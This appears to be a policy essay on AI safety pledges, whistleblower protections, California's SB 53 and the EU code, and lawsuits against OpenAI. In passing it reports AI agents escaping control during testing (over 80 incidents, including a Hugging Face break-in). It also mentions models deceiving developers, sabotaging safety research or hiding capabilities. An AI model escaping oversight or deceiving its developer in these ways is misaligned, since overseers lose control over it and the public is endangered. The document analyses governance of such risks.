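Hindsight may make the executives look worse than they were. Managers at a large company presumably receive many warnings, some of them unfounded, and emails about disasters that never happened are unlikely to leak. To judge how well OpenAI handles warnings, one would need to know how many justified ones it received and what share of them it acted on, but neither figure is public.

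### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter disputing this on October 8, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company also sent its staff an internal memo.

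OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not explain what the researchers had done, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

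Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said it gave him no further details. Talking to METR was his job, because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

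Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, particularly if the rule was unclear or had recently changed. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details of a personnel matter, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent to METR and others.

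For the staff who remain, this may matter less than one would expect. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." People who are unsure what is allowed tend to avoid anything that might not be. The three say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has measured the effect, but the dismissals could plausibly make many employees simultaneously less willing to speak, as in the example of the 20 colleagues.

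The dismissals may also make outside audits less useful. An evaluator who spends a few days at a company depends on its staff to explain its records and suggest where else to look. Employees who worry that they could be fired for an answer will probably answer more cautiously, even when the company has invited the evaluator.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, the three researchers urged the company to keep its promise to allow independent safety monitors inside. They also made the promise public. They could do this openly partly because they had already lost their jobs.

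### Shares, secrecy, departures and loyalty

Business Insider notes that shares often make up most of a technology worker's pay. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 put a daily price on its employees' holdings. An employee with $4 million of shares in an AI company would lose $400,000 if exposing a broken promise lowered the share price by 10 percent, even if the company never retaliated. An employee who was dismissed could also lose shares they had not yet received. By contrast, the healthcare whistleblowers stood to gain tens of millions of dollars.

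Wealth can also make employees more willing to speak out, because those who have sold enough shares to live on can afford to lose their jobs. A listing therefore gives staff who are still waiting for shares more reason to keep quiet, but makes it easier for long-serving staff to leave and speak. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report concerns about accounting, though a skipped safety test would not normally count as an accounting matter.

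Confidentiality still limits what employees can say, even when they are free to criticise the company. AI companies have real secrets to protect, including their training methods and the weaknesses in their security, and evidence of a broken safety promise will often contain some of them. Employees who disclose that evidence risk dismissal or a lawsuit, but without it they may sound as vague as the signatories of 2024.

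The staff most worried about safety may also be the first to leave. In 2024, Fortune found that OpenAI's new employees often came from product, sales and marketing. Someone who joined to sell subscriptions is less likely to know what the safety framework requires or to notice when the company falls short of it. Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge gradually goes out of date. Some OpenAI employees are still concerned about safety. By the three researchers' count, 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than sending an email with just one.

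Belief in the company's mission gives employees a reason to object when the company falls short, but also a reason to keep the objection internal. Employees who think their employer is more careful than its rivals may fear that a scandal would mainly help a less careful one. Korbak and colleagues criticised their dismissal by OpenAI, but also wrote that its mission had been "central to our lives" and that they were immensely proud to have worked there.

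### What California law protects

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives employees of frontier developers some of what the signatories of the 2024 letter asked for. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger to a manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority, or use contracts to stop them from reporting it. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

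The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge deciding whether to block a dismissal temporarily must consider its chilling effect on other staff. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the employee who made a report every month on any investigation, and share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter.

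The most important provision for safety pledges covers more people. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, large developers must now follow their own published frameworks, so a breach can violate the law, and any employee may report that violation to the authorities. Employees can now ask the attorney general to investigate a breach, where previously they could complain only that the company had broken its word.

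The protection has large gaps, as the table shows.

| What a person does | Protected? |
|---|---|
| An employee tells the attorney general that a large developer is not following its framework | Yes, with reasonable cause |
| A safety employee tells a manager about a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | Yes, for the types of incident that the law covers |
| An employee warns a manager of a smaller danger that breaks no law | No |
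| An employee takes concerns to an outside evaluator such as METR | Not among the recipients the law lists |
| An employee tells a journalist | Not explicitly |
| A contractor reports a danger | Probably not |

Early drafts of the law also covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press. Their omission from the final version matters because AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. LawAI also warns that companies might work out who sent an anonymous report, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although the employee can also sue for damages.

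SB 53 might not have made much difference in the 2026 cases. The two employees who warned about monitoring reported to their superiors, but the law would have protected them only if they had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe or a breach of the law. Even a protected warning obliges executives only to investigate and reply. METR is not on the law's list of recipients, so Korbak's conversations with it would not be covered, although his job required them. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, which did not visibly increase whistleblowing about fraud, SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not reward them.

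### Has scrutiny by staff changed what companies do?

So far, employees have done more to reveal AI companies' conduct than to change it. Their clearest success was getting OpenAI to withdraw its exit terms, which concerned how the company treated its staff. On safety, OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the break-in, not after the emails.

This record probably understates employees' influence, because their successes are less visible than their failures. If an engineer persuades a manager to rerun a test, journalists are unlikely to hear about it. A manager may also keep a promise because too many people would know if the company broke it. Dyck and colleagues had the same problem when they studied fraud, because their data could not include frauds that companies had prevented or caught early.

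SB 53's internal reporting channel could make some of these successes visible. Large developers must already share the reports and their responses with their directors each quarter, so they have to record them in some form. If developers also published how many reports they received and how many led to a change, outsiders could see whether companies now respond differently to warnings like those of early 2026.

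## Are the pledges still voluntary once the law refers to them?

SB 53 makes a large developer's own safety framework binding, so it can also protect employees who report that the developer has broken it. Each company still decides what its framework contains, but California can fine a company for not following the framework it has published. Chemical companies faced no such penalty for ignoring the Responsible Care codes.

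### What California requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties apply only to large developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but does not need a framework.

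*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of them, as the table shows.

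| Subject | What the law requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Describe how it defines and assesses thresholds | Where the thresholds are |
| Safeguards | Describe them and apply them as described | How strong they are |
| Outside assessors | Describe how it uses them | How much they examine |
| Risks from internal use | Send the state summaries of its assessments | The schedule, if it is reasonable |
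| Revisions | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | What to change, and why |

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception does not cover the duty to follow the framework. If a company mistakenly but honestly says it ran a required test, the exception might excuse the statement but not the failure to run the test.

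A company can still loosen its promises. It has to justify any "material modification", but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the term. A general justification could also leave many individual changes unmentioned, like the silent revisions that Zhu counted. The 30 days allowed for explaining a change appear to start when the change is made. If so, a company could weaken a rule on March 1, release a model on March 2 that would have broken the old rule, and explain the change on March 31.

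*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it. Suppose a company would gain $200 million by skipping two months of testing and has a 50 percent chance of being fined for it. If the state treats this as one violation, the expected fine is at most $500,000. The fine would have to be $400 million to cancel out the gain. For a large developer, the fine therefore matters much less than the publicity and investigation that might come with it.

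An earlier version of California's bill was stricter. It would have required an independent auditor to check each year, from 2030, whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It would also have required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators removed both requirements. Without the audit, the state has to rely mostly on companies' own reports, employees and whatever it can obtain through an investigation.

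### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union reached a similar arrangement, but there the law came first. Its AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do so. Companies can choose not to sign it, but they must then satisfy the law by other means. Meta declined to sign that summer, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

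Signatories write their own frameworks, as in California, but the code specifies in more detail what these should contain. Whenever they update a framework, they must record how and why they changed it in a changelog, with a version number and date. This is somewhat stricter than California's rule, because companies must describe the change as well as justify it. The changelog goes to the EU's AI Office with the framework, but companies have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where necessary. Fines can also be much larger than in California, at up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

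Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed with its RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), says SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report calls California's approach "trust but verify" because companies design their own safety practices and public bodies then check the companies' claims.

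### When did legal oversight make self-policing work?

The best older evidence on combining voluntary commitments with law comes from air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations and commit to preventing new ones. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out when such commitments improved compliance.

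Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a company's wish to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

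The first result is encouraging for laws like SB 53 only if someone monitors the companies closely. Clean Air Act inspectors can visit a plant and measure its emissions, but SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections of AI companies. The second result suggests that a framework may mean less at a company that wrote one only because the law required it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published theirs before SB 53 existed, so this concern applies more to companies that adopted frameworks later. The third result gives reason to doubt that a self-written framework would reform the least careful developer.

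The Clean Air Act set limits that a facility could not rewrite, so Short and Toffel could compare its conduct with an external standard, whereas the standard under SB 53 is mostly the company's own text. Some of the apparent effect of surveillance in their study may also reflect differences between facilities, because regulators do not choose at random which ones to inspect.

### The first alleged breach

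The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework required for such a model. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

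OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the framework required these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. It had relied on indirect tests and its own experts’ judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

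OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 53, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. If a court agreed with Calvin, the clarification would look more like a revision made on the day the old rule became inconvenient, whereas OpenAI would have complied fully if the court accepted its reading.

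The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute shows that the law changes the consequences of vague wording without making the wording clearer. Before 2026, an ambiguous promise protected a company mainly from criticism, but now it can also protect the company from a fine. Still, being publicly accused of breaking the law is more serious than being accused of inconsistency, and OpenAI had to defend its reading in detail within days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because companies can choose their own plans and change them as needed.

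### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two older laws as the basis for the suit, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair or fraudulent ones, so the state could still cite a breach of another law, such as SB 53, to support its case.

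Bonta alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. He also alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies and, weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The public nuisance claim is that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

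The older laws suit this case better than SB 53 in some respects. OpenAI could argue that the break-in did not breach its framework, because the rule on safeguards during development did not yet apply to any of its models. A deception claim under the older laws can cover anything the company told the public, even if it is not in the framework. So a company that falsely said it had kept the Joint Commitment of 2026 might face such a claim, although the pledge itself has no legal force.

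California officials have also said that the break-in fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. The law covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside tests designed to elicit it. These conditions leave much open to dispute.

The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The penalty for one violation is therefore far below the maximum under SB 53, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 100,000 misled customers, a defendant would owe $250 million. The state also seeks court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, which could cost the company more than the penalties.

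Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the break-in. These are fair points about OpenAI's conduct afterwards, but they do not address the allegation that its earlier statements were misleading.

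Through the investigation, a regulator with subpoenas has already obtained a figure that journalists and evaluators had not. By Bonta's account, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In the repeated game described earlier, the investigation raises the chance of detection, and a court order would add a consequence.

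It is much less clear that the law has made companies keep their promises. The break-in happened more than six months after SB 53 took effect, and the state sued four months after that. The court has not yet ruled on Bonta's allegations, and no one can observe how many breaches the law has prevented.

Private groups are trying the same route. On November 12, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They could not have sought SB 53's penalties, which are reserved for the attorney general. If courts allow such suits, companies will face enforcement by private groups as well as by an attorney general with limited staff.

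### Can a broken pledge be evidence of negligence?

A pledge can also gain legal weight even if no law mentions it. If an AI model injures someone, the victim can sue the developer for negligence, and the court must decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Courts often start with what similar companies do. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* how a pledge could help set the standard of reasonable care. If most developers test whether their models could help someone make bioweapons, and experts agree that this is sensible, a developer that skips the test will find it harder to argue that it was careful.

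Common practice is only a starting point, however. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. American courts later expressed this reasoning as a formula. A precaution is reasonable if

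*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is its cost, *P* is the probability of the harm that it would prevent and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose a $10 million test would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The test is worth 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million, so a court might find it negligent to skip the test even if no competitor runs it.

The tugboat principle matters for AI because companies can loosen their safety frameworks together. If common practice alone determined negligence, each company's retreat would lower the legal standard for the others. Under the tugboat principle, a court could still find them all negligent. A company's old framework could even become evidence against it, since it would show that the company knew about a danger and once considered a precaution practical.

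Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. That is plausible in principle, but negligence law is a weak way to enforce most safety promises. A victim has to show that a company's carelessness caused an injury, so if the company skips a test and nothing happens, nobody has a claim. Hugging Face could identify who harmed it, but it reported that the intruders accessed only five customer datasets, so its losses may be modest.

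### Reasons to promise less

A company that can be punished for breaking a promise has a reason to make a weaker one. Suppose a company expects to release ten models, testing nine for eight weeks and one for five. It would break a promise of eight weeks once but keep a promise of four weeks every time. The weaker promise raises its compliance from 90 to 100 percent without changing how long it tests any model. A legal adviser would recommend the weaker promise, and a regulator who looked only at compliance would prefer it too.

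SB 53 limits this a little by requiring companies to address all ten subjects, so they can no longer delete their frameworks, as they could before 2026. But they can fill the required headings with modest promises, or leave out their newest precautions. OpenAI's monitoring of training in late 2026 went well beyond its written framework. Once the company adds those practices to the framework, as it says it is preparing to do, any lapse could become a violation. The wording it chooses will help show how much the law discourages firm promises.

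Anthropic keeps its legal duties and its voluntary commitments in separate documents. To comply with SB 53, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can exceed or differ from what the law requires.

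Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally binding framework lets a company retain ambitious goals that lawyers would probably want to remove from the framework. It also shows readers which promises the company accepts as legal duties. But the promises that attract the most attention may have no legal backing. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. Because the pledge was in the voluntary policy, the law's duties to follow the framework and justify changes arguably never applied to it.

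A court might not fully accept this separation. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy could fit that description whatever Anthropic calls it. The ban on misleading statements is also broader than the duty to comply, since it covers what a company says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore drop a voluntary promise freely, but it would risk violating the ban if it claimed to be keeping a promise it had broken.

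The incentive to promise less may also be weaker than it appears. A $1 million fine is too small to deter a large developer from breaking a promise, so it is also too small to justify rewriting a framework to avoid it. Lawsuits are a larger risk, but careful records can help. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the nuclear industry, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thoroughly documenting safety governance can significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. This gives careful companies a reason to write down what they do, though careless ones have more reason to stay vague.

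### Rehearsal for law, or a substitute for it?

Wildeford sees voluntary pledges as an early stage of regulation. Individual companies try out safety practices, governments and industry groups turn these into joint commitments, and the ones that work become best practice. If too few companies follow them, legislators can make them compulsory, already having some evidence that they are workable. In aviation, for example, airlines adopted standards through their associations, and those standards later formed the basis of federal rules.

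SB 53 developed in much the same way. California's legislature noted in the law's opening findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The companies that made the White House commitments also expected regulation to replace those commitments. Without the frameworks, legislators would have had to devise the rules themselves or go without any.

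Wildeford doubts that this process is fast enough for AI, since aviation had decades to develop its standards. He also fears that competition will push companies to cut corners in the meantime, and that a catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it. The first step was quick in California, where SB 53 took effect only 28 months after the first framework in September 2023. But legislators saved time by making companies' existing promises binding instead of deciding what the promises should be.

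The opposing view is that companies offer pledges to prevent stricter laws, as American utilities did with the Climate Challenge. While California legislators were still considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The company argued that this would make state rules fit better with national and global ones. That aim is reasonable, and the EU code is backed by law, but an agreement with a federal agency might not be. In that case, a voluntary promise would have exempted a company from binding state requirements.

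Under California's SB 53, a state office may let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. A company that then fails to meet the federal standard has violated SB 53. The state law does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could still replace it.

Pledges can prepare the way for legislation, but they can also substitute for it. The frameworks gave California something to write into law, but they also made it easier to stop there, with self-written rules, a small fine and no audit. The next step would be for someone other than the company to judge whether its promises are good enough. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from the office of Rep. Trahan that Congress has not passed, originally would have had licensed outside bodies assess whether a very large developer's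 framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under such a law, a company could no longer improve its compliance record by promising less, because the assessor could reject the promise itself.
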